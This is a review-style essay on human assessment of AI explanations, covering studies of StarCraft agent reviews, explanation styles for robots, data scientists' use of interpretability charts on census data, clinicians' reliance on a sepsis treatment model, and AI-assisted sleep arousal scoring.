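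The experiment shows that the whole procedure works better than letting people search in their own way. This is useful to anyone designing a review, because more explanation alone wouldn't have produced the improvement. A designer who wanted a shorter procedure would still have to guess which parts to keep.

The researchers think the labels were valuable. Participants who used labels based on ideas about AI ("bad prediction"), arithmetic ("battlefield counting issues") or the game ("Nexus health") tended to score better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. The person who wrote "Nexus health" had noticed that a health bar was "low in the first state and then becomes full". But someone who understands the explanation well will probably both find more bugs and think of more informative labels. The correlations also seem to compare the points people earned under one type of label with their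 total points, which would make some correlation inevitable. To find out whether labels help, the researchers would need to give them to only some of the people using AAR/AI.

AAR/AI participants didn't report a significantly heavier workload, even though they took longer and answered more questions. This is encouraging because some people in the first study found the procedure repetitive, but 14 of the 65 participants didn't complete the workload questionnaire.

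### Finding faults and deciding when to rely

People would probably find fewer bugs in an ordinary explanation than they did in this experiment. Participants in pilot sessions had rarely noticed some of the agent's natural errors, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten bugs. For example, they changed one prediction so that four buildings appeared to have produced 21 marines. The unaltered bug was a single missing marine, and nobody in the comparison group found it. Both groups saw the same bugs, so the exaggeration doesn't make the comparison unfair. But people using AAR/AI still earned less than a quarter of the available points, even with the larger errors. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were probably too short for the task.

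The instructions encouraged participants to be suspicious. The researcher told everyone that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems, and added, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." Both explanations they reviewed contained bugs. Someone who distrusted everything the agent did could have achieved high recall. The experiment therefore measures how well people find faults, but not whether they would also approve the agent's good decisions. To measure calibration, the researchers would need to include sound decisions and count how often people wrongly rejected them.

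A bug in the explanation doesn't always make the agent's decision wrong. Some of the bugs concerned purchases that the agent had rated lowest. If it predicts an impossible army after a purchase it would have rejected anyway, the error doesn't change its move. The assessor still learns that the agent's predictions are unreliable, but in a safety-critical system they would also need to know whether such errors ever lead to dangerous actions.

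The bugs were also easier to define than many real faults. Participants looked for broken rules and inconsistent numbers, many of which they could find by counting troops or comparing rows. This allowed the researchers to score the reports. But Khanna and colleagues want to help people such as the caregiver, who has to decide without an objectively right answer. She might have to judge whether a slightly late night-time alert is good enough for her grandfather.

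### Choosing what to review in a long game

In these studies, the researchers chose which of the agent's decisions people would review. A real assessor might face hundreds of decisions without knowing which ones matter. *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) describes a review tool redesigned to help with this. An assessor first looks at charts of the whole game and picks out suspicious moments, then predicts and watches individual decisions, and finally opens the agent's search tree. The tool asks AAR/AI questions at each level.

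Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented user called Jane, who knows StarCraft II well but isn't an AI expert. Jane sees on a chart that the health of one of the agent's Nexuses starts to fall sharply at decision 13. She looks back and finds that the enemy bought nine marines in that lane at decision 11, but the agent had predicted a single immortal. She expects the agent to defend the lane, but at the next decision it buys troops in the other lane. The search tree gives most of the agent's options a 98% or 99% chance of winning, so she concludes that the agent underestimated the threat.

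At decision 13, Jane finds two purchases that differ by only one marine, yet the agent gives one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. She blames the network that predicts the next state, but Khanna and colleagues traced a very similar bug to the network that estimates the chance of winning. She could check this by comparing the predicted states that follow the two purchases. If they are almost identical, the fault is probably in the estimate.

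The scenario clearly demonstrates the tool, but Jane is invented, so her success isn't evidence that other people would succeed. The charts might have helped Penney and colleagues' students notice new bases, or they might have been one more distraction.

### Using the questions to study mental models

Researchers have also used AAR/AI questions to find out what people understand about an agent. In a study by Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, 69 people without an AI background watched two agents play a larger version of noughts and crosses. Before each move by one of the agents, participants predicted which square it would choose. After each of the three games, they answered two AAR/AI questions, one about what had happened and one about whether anything in the explanation had helped them understand why.

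Half the participants used the original explanations, and the rest used a version that the designers had revised with GenderMag, a method in which designers imagine how people with different problem-solving habits would use a product. The revised version let people see the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing for each square. It also listed the five squares the agent had scored highest on its previous move. A square's score was its chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

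Hamid and colleagues scored what people wrote about the agent, adding points for correct ideas and deducting points for wrong ones. The average score was 129 with the revised explanations and 109 with the originals. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because the p-value of 0.049 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would have given about 0.10. People also earned points each time they expressed a correct idea, so those who wrote more could score higher without understanding more.

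The revised explanations didn't help people predict the agent's moves, and may have made their predictions slightly worse. The list of five squares seems to be part of the reason. It helped when the best squares stayed much the same from one move to the next, but misled people when the opponent had just changed the situation. At one such move in the first game, the agent's square wasn't on the list from the previous move, and 20 of the 34 people with the original explanations predicted it correctly, compared with 8 of the 35 with the revised ones.

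*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same experiment, measures how large such mistakes are rather than just marking each prediction right or wrong. The error is the difference between the agent's score for the square it chose and its score for the square the person predicted. If the agent gives its chosen square a score of 60%, predicting a square that scores 58% is an error of 2 percentage points, while predicting one that scores −20% is an error of 80 points. With this measure, the two groups differed visibly on six of the 17 predictions. The list appeared to help people on three and mislead them on the other three.

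As in the four-towers game, better descriptions of the agent didn't lead to better predictions. A researcher who relied only on the written answers would have concluded that the revised explanations were better.

### Reviewing a task with an AI teammate

Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024) return to the idea of a team, which AAR/AI had given up, in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*. They started from the military and medical versions of the review and designed an "after-action explanation" for people who work alongside an AI agent.

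In their example, a person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. One of the agents they provide can collect materials and make tools but can't place blocks, so it needs the person to finish the house. Afterwards, the person can replay the task from both teammates' points of view and type questions about what the agent did. GPT-4, a large language model, answers them using a record of what the agent observed and did, and notes on how the agent works. The person can then try another task with the agent and see whether they work together better.

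This kind of review gives the assessor more freedom than AAR/AI does. Someone who wonders why the agent kept collecting wood when they needed stone can ask directly, then follow up. But they may never ask about a problem they didn't notice, whereas AAR/AI requires people to answer the same questions about every decision they review.

The assessor also has to judge the answers. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour, based on the robot's logs, were clear but not consistently accurate. Such explanations could leave a person with a convincing but false account of their teammate. It should be possible to check for such errors with the agent that collects materials, because it follows a decision tree and the system records which branch it was using at each logged event.

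## Readers with and without AI training

The AAR/AI studies excluded people who had taken an AI class, so they can't show whether AI training makes someone a better judge of an agent. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed the same robots to AI students and to people with no AI background, and asked both groups to justify their opinions of the robots.

Participants imagined that they were space explorers stranded inside a protective dome on another planet. They watched videos of robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food, and had no way of controlling them. Each of the three robots succeeded in one video and failed in another. All three took exactly the same steps, which came from a single reinforcement learning agent, and differed only in what they expressed as they moved:

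- The rationale robot gave a reason for each action in everyday language, sometimes with a joke.
- The plain-statement robot only announced the action, as in "I will move right".
- The numbers robot displayed the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each possible action. The researchers didn't say what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

Participants then ranked the robots from first to third on five dimensions, without ties. The dimensions were how understandable each robot's explanations were, how confident participants were in its ability to do the task, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance after it failed. They also had to write a reason for every ranking.

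The AI group had 96 students from an AI course at a large American university, who had already taken exams on topics such as reinforcement learning. The other group had 53 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers screened out engineers and computer scientists, and accepted only workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. On a five-point knowledge test, the students averaged 4.73 and the workers 0.91.

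### How the two groups ranked the robots

The table shows the preferences that were statistically significant within each group.

| Dimension | AI students | Workers with no AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Rationale above the other two | Rationale and plain statements above numbers |
| Intelligence | Rationale, then numbers, then plain statements | No clear preference |
| Understandability | Rationale, then plain statements, then numbers | Rationale and plain statements above numbers |
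| Second chance | Rationale above the other two | Rationale and plain statements above numbers |
| Friendliness | Rationale, then plain statements, then numbers | Rationale, then plain statements, then numbers |

Ehsan and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two groups ranked the rationale robot. The workers ranked the plain-statement robot higher than the students did on all five dimensions. Overall, the students had about twice the workers' odds of giving the numbers robot a better rank.

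The students found the plain statements easier to understand but thought the numbers robot was more intelligent. Their preference for numbers may partly reflect a low opinion of the plain-statement robot, since one robot can rise in a ranking just because another falls. The students ranked the plain-statement robot significantly lower for intelligence than the workers did (p = 0.031), while the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers robot (p = 0.178). Some students recognised that a programmer could produce the plain statements very easily, and one described them as "print-statements triggered by an action".

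### How people read intelligence into numbers

The first two authors separately labelled the written reasons, often with participants' own phrases. They merged their lists of labels, looked for connections between the labels and grouped them into themes, then compared the themes across the two groups and the five dimensions. The paper describes how common each view was with words like "many" and "a small minority", so the quotations show that some people reasoned in these ways but not how many did.

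Some students took the numbers as evidence of a method, even when they couldn't say what the method was. One admitted not understanding it but wrote, "I could see that it was using some mathematical calculations". Another thought the numbers robot would be the most useful to debug, "if I were to understand what that numbers mean". A third wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things", and expected to be able to diagnose the robot with techniques from the AI course.

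Several workers also saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence, but for nearly the opposite reason. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one explained. Another wrote that the numbers had an "aura of higher intelligence". Others associated numbers with precision and assumed that a precise robot must be clever.

Ehsan and colleagues propose that each group used a different heuristic, or mental shortcut. The students had learned to associate mathematics with logic and problems they could solve, probably because that association had worked for them before. The workers associated what they couldn't understand with complex reasoning, and complex reasoning with intelligence. Both shortcuts let people form an opinion of the robot without working out what the numbers meant. In the terms of Schlicker and colleagues' model, both groups detected the same cue but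 interpreted it differently.

People also used the explanations in ways the designers hadn't intended. Some workers used the plain statements to check that the robot was doing what it claimed, and one was reassured that "nothing crazy is going on". This check was sensible but revealed very little here, because the software triggered a fixed phrase for each action. The statement would have matched the movement even if the robot had been walking into the lava.

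The proposed shortcuts are an interpretation, and the researchers say future work should test them. Participants had to explain their reasons after the task, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect people in that situation to offer whatever sounds plausible. An AI student who credits the robot with an algorithm may only be writing what AI students are supposed to notice. This account fits less well for the worker who called the robot intelligent because its output made no sense, since few people would consider that a good reason.

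### Was the confidence in numbers unwarranted?

Ehsan and colleagues say both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers". They point out that Q-values show which action the agent rates highest but not why, so nobody could have diagnosed much from them. The criticism is fair for people who were impressed by numbers they couldn't interpret.

The researchers say that students "projected meaning on the numbers", which is less fair to the small minority who worked out that each number represented an action and that the robot chose the highest. A few also guessed correctly that the numbers were estimates of utility. Someone who knew which number belonged to which action could have predicted the robot's next move, so for these students AI training made the numbers more informative.

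The numbers also did little to increase the students' trust. The students preferred the rationale robot on every dimension. They thought the numbers robot seemed more intelligent than the plain-statement one, but they were no more confident in it. The study doesn't show whether they would have relied on it, because no participant had to rely on any of the robots.

The three robots behaved identically, so the correct ranking of their ability was a tie, which the researchers didn't allow. They also told participants to pay special attention to how each robot explained its actions. The study is therefore good evidence of which cues people use when they have little other information, but it can't show how much weight they would have given the numbers if one robot had reached the food more often than the others.

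The rationale robot's explanations deserve as much suspicion as the numbers, because fluent reasons may mislead people at least as easily, and both groups liked them best. The robot used a machine translation model to generate plausible reasons for the agent's behaviour, as if a person had made the moves and described their thoughts. The agent had simply chosen the action with the highest Q-value. One student thought the robot must have "a great deal of intelligence" to talk as it did, although its way of talking had no effect on its choice of route.

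In 2021, the researchers presented three main findings, which were the confidence in numbers, the unintended uses and the appeal of humanlike communication. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, lists only the first two.

### Data scientists and a model with known faults

An earlier study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), tested people whose job is to build and evaluate models. The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often encountered. They then built examples of these problems into a task and watched 11 others do it, to see whether an interpretability tool (software that shows how a model arrives at its predictions) would help them notice the problems.

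The model used data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, such as age or education, so a chart can show each effect separately. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each of a trained model's predictions among the features. Participants could explore the data and the charts, and then answered questions that touched on each problem.

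| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The data recorded education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| The bands for weekly working hours were arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
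| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

The researchers marked generously, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying that a point needed more testing. The problem that most people noticed was also the easiest, because the question asked directly whether the 1994 model would work on current data. For the last four problems in the table, participants made 11 of 44 possible discoveries (25%). Yet on a scale from one to seven, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

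The replaced ages, for example, produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38, which one participant noticed and then accepted: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, P8, ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, concluded, "All's good!" and rated their confidence at seven out of seven. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to reproduce the error.

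P8 also trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". Schlicker and colleagues would count popularity as a cue too, but it's a cue about the tool, and the fault was in the data. P4, by contrast, became sceptical after failing to understand how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer.

In a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, the researchers used the same data and models but gave about half the participants sabotaged explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't just responding to the presence of a chart. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and few people in any group explicitly mentioned suspicions.

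Overall, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness to deploy as low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds thought it was ready. Some made up explanations to fit the charts. One participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit assets.

Only 5.6% of people could accurately say what the charts of individual predictions measured, and 1.9% could do so for the other two kinds of chart. This was a strict test, because repeating the axis label didn't count as accurate. Even so, about half the answers for each kind of chart showed no understanding.

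### Did experience protect them?

The 2020 survey's figures suggest that expertise helps people judge a model. People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those who had used it for longer also had less confidence in the model and were less willing to deploy it, which was better judgement given the planted faults. However, the relationships with confidence were weak (r = −0.27 for the model and −0.17 for the explanations), and Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned these analyses. There were also exceptions. One participant with only two months' experience worried about the spike around 38, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the sabotaged charts.

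The tools and models are now several years old. Later work has examined whether the charts contributed to the problem. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 119 machine learning practitioners to five groups. One group worked without a ready-made interpretability tool, two had static charts from GAMs or SHAP, and two had interactive tools from Microsoft or Google. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about an altered version of the same census data.

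The group without a tool got 59% of the answers right, while the other four groups got between 41% and 44%. It also spent about 20 minutes on the questions on average, and every other group spent less than five. The researchers think people with charts settled for the first answer that seemed good enough. People without charts more often read the documentation and wrote their own code, so they had to engage with the data.

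The scores are even worse than they look, because picking at random would have scored 40% on average. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct. The people with tools scored barely higher than 40%, but they weren't picking at random. When they were wrong, they had mostly chosen an option that the researchers had designed to look obvious from the charts.

The group without a tool could still see some explanations. Participants could open a hint for each question, and at least one hint contained the chart that the other groups saw from the start. This group opened about three of the five hints on average, twice as many as people with static charts. But people with interactive tools opened at least as many and still did badly, so hints alone can't explain the difference. The experiment may show that charts do less harm when people have to look for them,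 rather than that people judge models best with no charts at all.

In this study, neither experience with machine learning nor experience with interpretability tools predicted how much time or effort people spent, or how accurate they were. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answers that the charts made tempting. More accurate participants tended to be less confident (r = −0.25), but this may be partly because the group without a tool was both more accurate and less confident.

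Practitioners sometimes use these tools well. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), an interview study of ten practitioners, most successfully used a tool to answer questions about a model but struggled with some of the underlying concepts, such as how likely each outcome was before accounting for any evidence. The paper recommends good tutorials even for experienced users. Tutorials may not be enough, though, because the data scientists in the 2020 study also had a tutorial.

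### Knowing about AI and knowing about the task

None of these studies compared experts and novices on a model with known faults. Kaur and colleagues excluded people who rated their machine learning experience below three out of seven, and the minimum was two in the 2024 experiment. The results can be evidence that experience with machine learning doesn't prevent mistakes, but not that it makes no difference, because neither study included a group with no such experience, which might have done much worse. In the 2024 experiment, people with tools could hardly have scored much lower, but an untrained group without a tool might have.

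Ehsan and colleagues' untrained group differed from the students in more than AI training. The workers also had no knowledge of programming, and they came from an online labour market instead of a university course. The students had recently sat exams on the type of agent in the videos, which may have made them more likely to think about algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that students from other subjects would be a natural comparison group for future work. They chose AI students partly because these students might go on to build such systems, but the study can't show whether experienced developers would share the students' confidence in numbers.

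Expertise in AI, such as knowing what a Q-value is, is also different from expertise in the task, which lets a person judge whether the agent's action was a good one. The StarCraft studies recruited players who knew about such games but not about AI, and intensive-care doctors know far more about their patients than about the model that advises on treatment. Nobody had any relevant experience of the lava planet, so the comparison between students and workers doesn't show how a person who knew the terrain would have judged the robots.

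In the census studies, a reader with either kind of expertise could have recognised the income spike at age 38 as an error. A data scientist might have noticed that 38 was the average age, which is often used to fill in missing values, and an economist would know of no reason for incomes to jump at that age and fall back afterwards. The 11 participants were data scientists, who rated their familiarity with the dataset at only two out of seven on average.

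Knowledge of the task can also help people explain a fault away. The participant who mentioned inheritance defended the model with an everyday idea about who earns more and why. In the 2024 experiment, one practitioner relied mostly on "common sense" about age, occupation and working hours, and said it was possible to answer the questions without looking at which features most influenced the model. Reasoning this way can produce good guesses about incomes in general, but people who do it won't notice when the model has learned something else.

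AI training can make people ask more precise questions. Ehsan and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which business analysts used a system's accuracy score to judge whether the system was good or bad overall, while data scientists used it to think about different types of error. A manager deciding where to use the system needs to know about those errors, and needs someone who understands the business to say which would be costly.

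## Intensive-care clinicians and a treatment-recommending system

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they chose treatments for sepsis. The clinicians used real patients' records and saw recommendations from a working AI model.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and clinicians can raise it with intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can cause irregular heart rhythms. Guidelines recommend fluids first, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low, but leave room for judgement, and practice varies widely.

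### How the system chose a treatment

The system was a copy of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning model by Komorowski and others. The model learned from past cases because it could not be allowed to experiment on patients the way game-playing agents try out moves. Sivaraman and colleagues trained their copy on the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis.

The model divides each patient's stay into four-hour periods. For each period, it uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data to assign the patient to one of 750 states, which group similar patients. Its 25 possible treatments combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It estimates a Q-value for each treatment in each state from the past cases, using a reward that depends on survival, and recommends the treatment with the highest value.

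The researchers evaluated these choices without treating anyone, using a method called weighted importance sampling:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the reward for patient i's outcome. The weight wᵢ is larger the closer the patient's actual treatment was to what the model would have chosen. On a scale from −100 to 100, the model scored 83.8. But patients whose treatment was close to the model's choice may have differed from the rest in ways the weights don't correct for, and no trial had tested whether following the model saves lives.

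### Four patients and four displays

The participants were 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors in the unit), three fellows in training and six advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each treated four patients, in random order, during a video call. The display changed with each patient, always in this order:

1. No recommendation.
2. A recommendation in words.
3. The recommendation and a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's assigned state.
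4. The recommendation and a chart of five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often clinicians had given it to similar patients.

Clinicians made separate decisions about fluids and vasopressors, choosing for each treatment whether to start or increase it, leave it unchanged, or reduce or stop it. The system recommended exact doses, but the clinicians recorded only the direction of change. They then rated how difficult the case was and how confident they were in their choice. If they had seen a recommendation, they also rated how useful it was and how it affected their confidence.

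The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed with common practice. For a 76-year-old woman with low blood pressure, it recommended vasopressors and no change in fluids, whereas her real clinician had given more fluids and left vasopressors unchanged. These cases help show how clinicians handle disagreement, but they probably make disagreement look more frequent than it would be in ordinary work.

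The sessions produced 12.6 hours of recordings. The team divided the transcripts by patient, and two researchers coded the segments with 23 codes for decision-making behaviour, such as whether and why a clinician accepted part of the advice. They settled disagreements by discussion and report no agreement figure. The team also compared the recorded choices with the system's recommendation, the real clinician's decision and the majority choice of the attending physicians who had seen no recommendation. When a clinician's choice matched the system's recommendation, the transcripts help to show whether the system influenced it.

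### Four patterns of behaviour

Sivaraman and colleagues grouped clinicians whose transcripts had similar codes:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice never changed their decision | P5 chose fluids because the patient was young, had no heart problems and had lost more fluid than she had received |
| Negotiate | 12 | They weighed parts of the advice separately | P6 accepted vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some |
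| Consider | 3 | They either accepted the advice as a whole or decided for themselves | P9 was ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and followed the system |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of every recommendation | P16 chose the treatment with the highest score because "the data looked pretty good" |

The paper's introduction calls the last pattern "Rely", which is a better name because the pattern describes reliance, not trust.

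Seniority doesn't seem to explain the patterns. Both clinicians in the Trust group were attending physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored the system. However, the researchers classified each clinician from only three decisions made with the system. P9 deferred to it when unsure and dismissed it when confident, so P9 might have seemed to ignore it if the three patients had been easier.

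### How clinicians negotiated

Some clinicians accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. Some agreed with the system about fluids but not vasopressors, or the other way round. Others accepted the treatment but questioned the dose. The model's fluid doses were low because its dose ranges each covered an equal share of past doses, and most four-hour periods involved little fluid. P18 said of a recommendation for 75 millilitres over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." P8, by contrast, was willing to leave the dose to the system once they agreed on the treatment, because that was "one less decision."

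Clinicians also compromised on timing. P7 didn't really object to a small dose of a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. P22 did the reverse, postponing fluids after the system recommended a vasopressor.

Clinicians were more willing to reconsider their plans when a patient seemed stable. They also used the charts as evidence. P18 had wanted to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids, partly because the chart of alternatives showed that few clinicians had restarted them in similar cases. P24 rejected a recommendation because the other chart didn't show why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors. That chart could show only why the model had put the patient in a particular state, not why the model preferred one treatment for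 patients in that state.

Showing more of a system's reasoning can also reduce trust. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, found that unexpected reasoning often led to productive negotiation, but that clinicians quickly lost trust when the reasoning was medically implausible. In one case, the system flagged digestive disease when the relevant value in the patient's data was zero.

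The clinicians who negotiated rated the sepsis recommendations more useful than the others did, averaging 4.6 compared with 2.8 on a seven-point scale. They made up 12 of the 24 clinicians, but negotiation was less common than that suggests. Of the 72 decisions all the clinicians made with a recommendation, the system had no influence on 45. Clinicians fully adopted its advice in 12 and took only part of it in 15, about one in five. Even the negotiators made half their decisions without any influence from the system.

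### Higher ratings but similar decisions

Clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with words alone (p = 0.018). They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (p < 0.001). Results for the chart of alternatives were less conclusive. Clinicians' confidence in the treatment they had chosen did not differ significantly between the four displays, so the explanations may have felt reassuring without making clinicians noticeably more confident in their decisions.

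The explanations didn't measurably change how often clinicians agreed with the system either. Clinicians matched the system's choices on both fluids and vasopressors 33% of the time without seeing its recommendation, and about 42% of the time when they saw it, with or without a chart. With only 24 decisions for each display, that is a difference of about two decisions. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to test agreement properly. The displays also appeared in a fixed order, so ratings may have risen partly because clinicians got used to the system.

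The advice may have moved clinicians away from the usual treatment, but not all the way to the system's choice. Their agreement with the attending physicians' majority fell from 63% without a recommendation to 50% with one. However, the researchers calculated that majority from the attending physicians' choices without a recommendation, so those choices were bound to match it fairly often.

### What a yes-or-no measure misses

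If the researchers had recorded only whether each choice matched the system's, they would have misunderstood some of these decisions. They would have recorded a rejection when a clinician followed the advice on vasopressors but added fluids, and an acceptance when a clinician had already settled on the recommended treatment, even though the system had not changed that decision.

The measure would also have missed effects on clinicians' thinking. P17 gave fluids, as planned, but said that the recommendation "made me think more about starting vasopressors". Such reconsideration could help a doctor notice a neglected option, or waste time if the doctor was already right. On average, clinicians rated cases 1.08 points more difficult with the chart of alternatives than with no AI.

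Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) later argued in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that researchers should look beyond whether people accept advice. They had 25 physicians think aloud about complex sepsis cases, and observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams. They divided AI displays into pieces of information, such as an unusual feature of the case or what other clinicians had done, and found that these influenced reasoning in different ways. For example, some helped physicians resolve a contradiction, while others led them to consider an alternative treatment.

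### Why sepsis has no answer key

To judge calibration, a researcher needs to know when relying on the system would have been right. In the driving study, the researchers knew this because they had planted the agent's fault themselves. With sepsis, nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, and a patient may die after the best available decision or recover after a poor one. Clinical trials can show which treatments work better on average, but not what a particular patient needs in the next four hours.

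Comparing a recommendation with the guidelines doesn't show whether it is right either, because a system that departs from them may have made a mistake or found something clinicians could learn from. P12 couldn't see why the system wanted vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low, and said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." P19 objected to another recommendation because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Both may have been right, but Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that giving vasopressors early can help.

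Eleven clinicians mentioned examinations they would want to do at the bedside but couldn't do in the study. P21 would have settled a disagreement about fluids by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to predict how the patient would respond to them. The study may therefore have underestimated how well clinicians would judge the system in practice.

Expert ratings can partly substitute for an answer key. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments for six complex cases. An experiment with 228 physicians then tested advice from a different model. Without advice, physicians chose a treatment that the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only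 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. The improvement over no advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the physicians did better than the recommendations alone, which shows that they corrected many poor ones.

They seem to have done this partly by choosing treatments one step away from the recommendation on a grid of fluids and vasopressors. When the advice was poor, they chose these neighbouring treatments 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice. When the advice was good, they did so less often than physicians without advice (21.3% versus 48.7%). Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", which closely resembles negotiation.

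Physicians also chose the exact recommended treatment more often than they would have without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. A yes-or-no measure would have shown only this apparently indiscriminate reliance, not the adaptation. The panel's ratings are expert opinion, so they can't prove which treatment would have saved a patient.

### Trust and accuracy in sleep scoring

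Researchers can also struggle to find a clear standard for diagnostic tasks. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark arousals in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. Arousals are brief interruptions of sleep, and doctors use the marks to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

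Each scorer marked arousals in recordings from four patients, covering about three hours of sleep per patient. For two patients, scorers first worked manually and then revised their marks with AI suggestions. For the other two, they had suggestions from the start. In each pair, one recording came with black-box assistance, which only marked likely arousals, and the other came with transparent assistance, which also showed the model's confidence and the signals that contributed most to its predictions.

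On a scale from one to ten, the scorers' average confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4. Their average trust was 7.3 for the black-box AI and 8.8 for the transparent one. With eight people, the small difference between 8.4 and 8.8 is weak evidence, particularly because the first is a rating of confidence in oneself and the second is a rating of trust in a system.

Kraft and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked arousals that are correct with the share of all arousals found, and has a maximum of 1. They calculated it against two standards. The first was a consensus among the eight scorers and the clinician who had originally marked the recordings, all working without AI. The second was the original clinical marks alone, which were the kind of marks the AI had learned from.

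| | F1 against the consensus | F1 against the clinical marks |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Scorers after checking with AI | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AI alone | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The AI significantly improved scorers' agreement with the clinical marks (p = 0.012), but not with the consensus. With its help, they found more of the consensus arousals but also added more false ones. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the AI moved scorers towards the clinical marks, the standard it had been trained on. The consensus is not neutral either, because the scorers' unaided marks had helped to form it. The people who formed the consensus agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.11).

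The study reports that transparent assistance improved performance by about 30% over black-box assistance when scorers used the AI to check their work. This figure compares each scorer's F1 with the AI's F1 on the same recording. But everyone had transparent assistance with one patient and black-box assistance with another, and the AI did worse on the first patient, which inflated the scorers' relative improvement with transparent assistance. Their actual F1 scores were 0.59 with transparent assistance and 0.52 with black-box assistance, a difference of about 13%. When they had suggestions from the start, they scored slightly lower with transparent assistance (0.54) than with black-box assistance (0.58). Transparent assistance also took about twice as long. The evidence that transparent assistance improved accuracy is therefore weaker than the trust ratings might suggest.

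Kraft and colleagues describe the trust of one scorer, HU-5, as misplaced. HU-5 said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Measured against the consensus, HU-5 made 156 false marks alone and 236 after checking with the AI. In another session, HU-5 looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes, but HU-5's total was closer than anyone else's to the number of arousals in the clinical marks. Whether HU-5 trusted the AI too much therefore depends partly on whether the consensus or the clinical marks are the right standard.

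### What clinicians want to know before first use

Some clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study said they would decide whether to trust such a system before using it. P17 would read about its methods and either adopt it or "shoot holes in it". P9 wanted a study in a leading medical journal to show that it improved outcomes.

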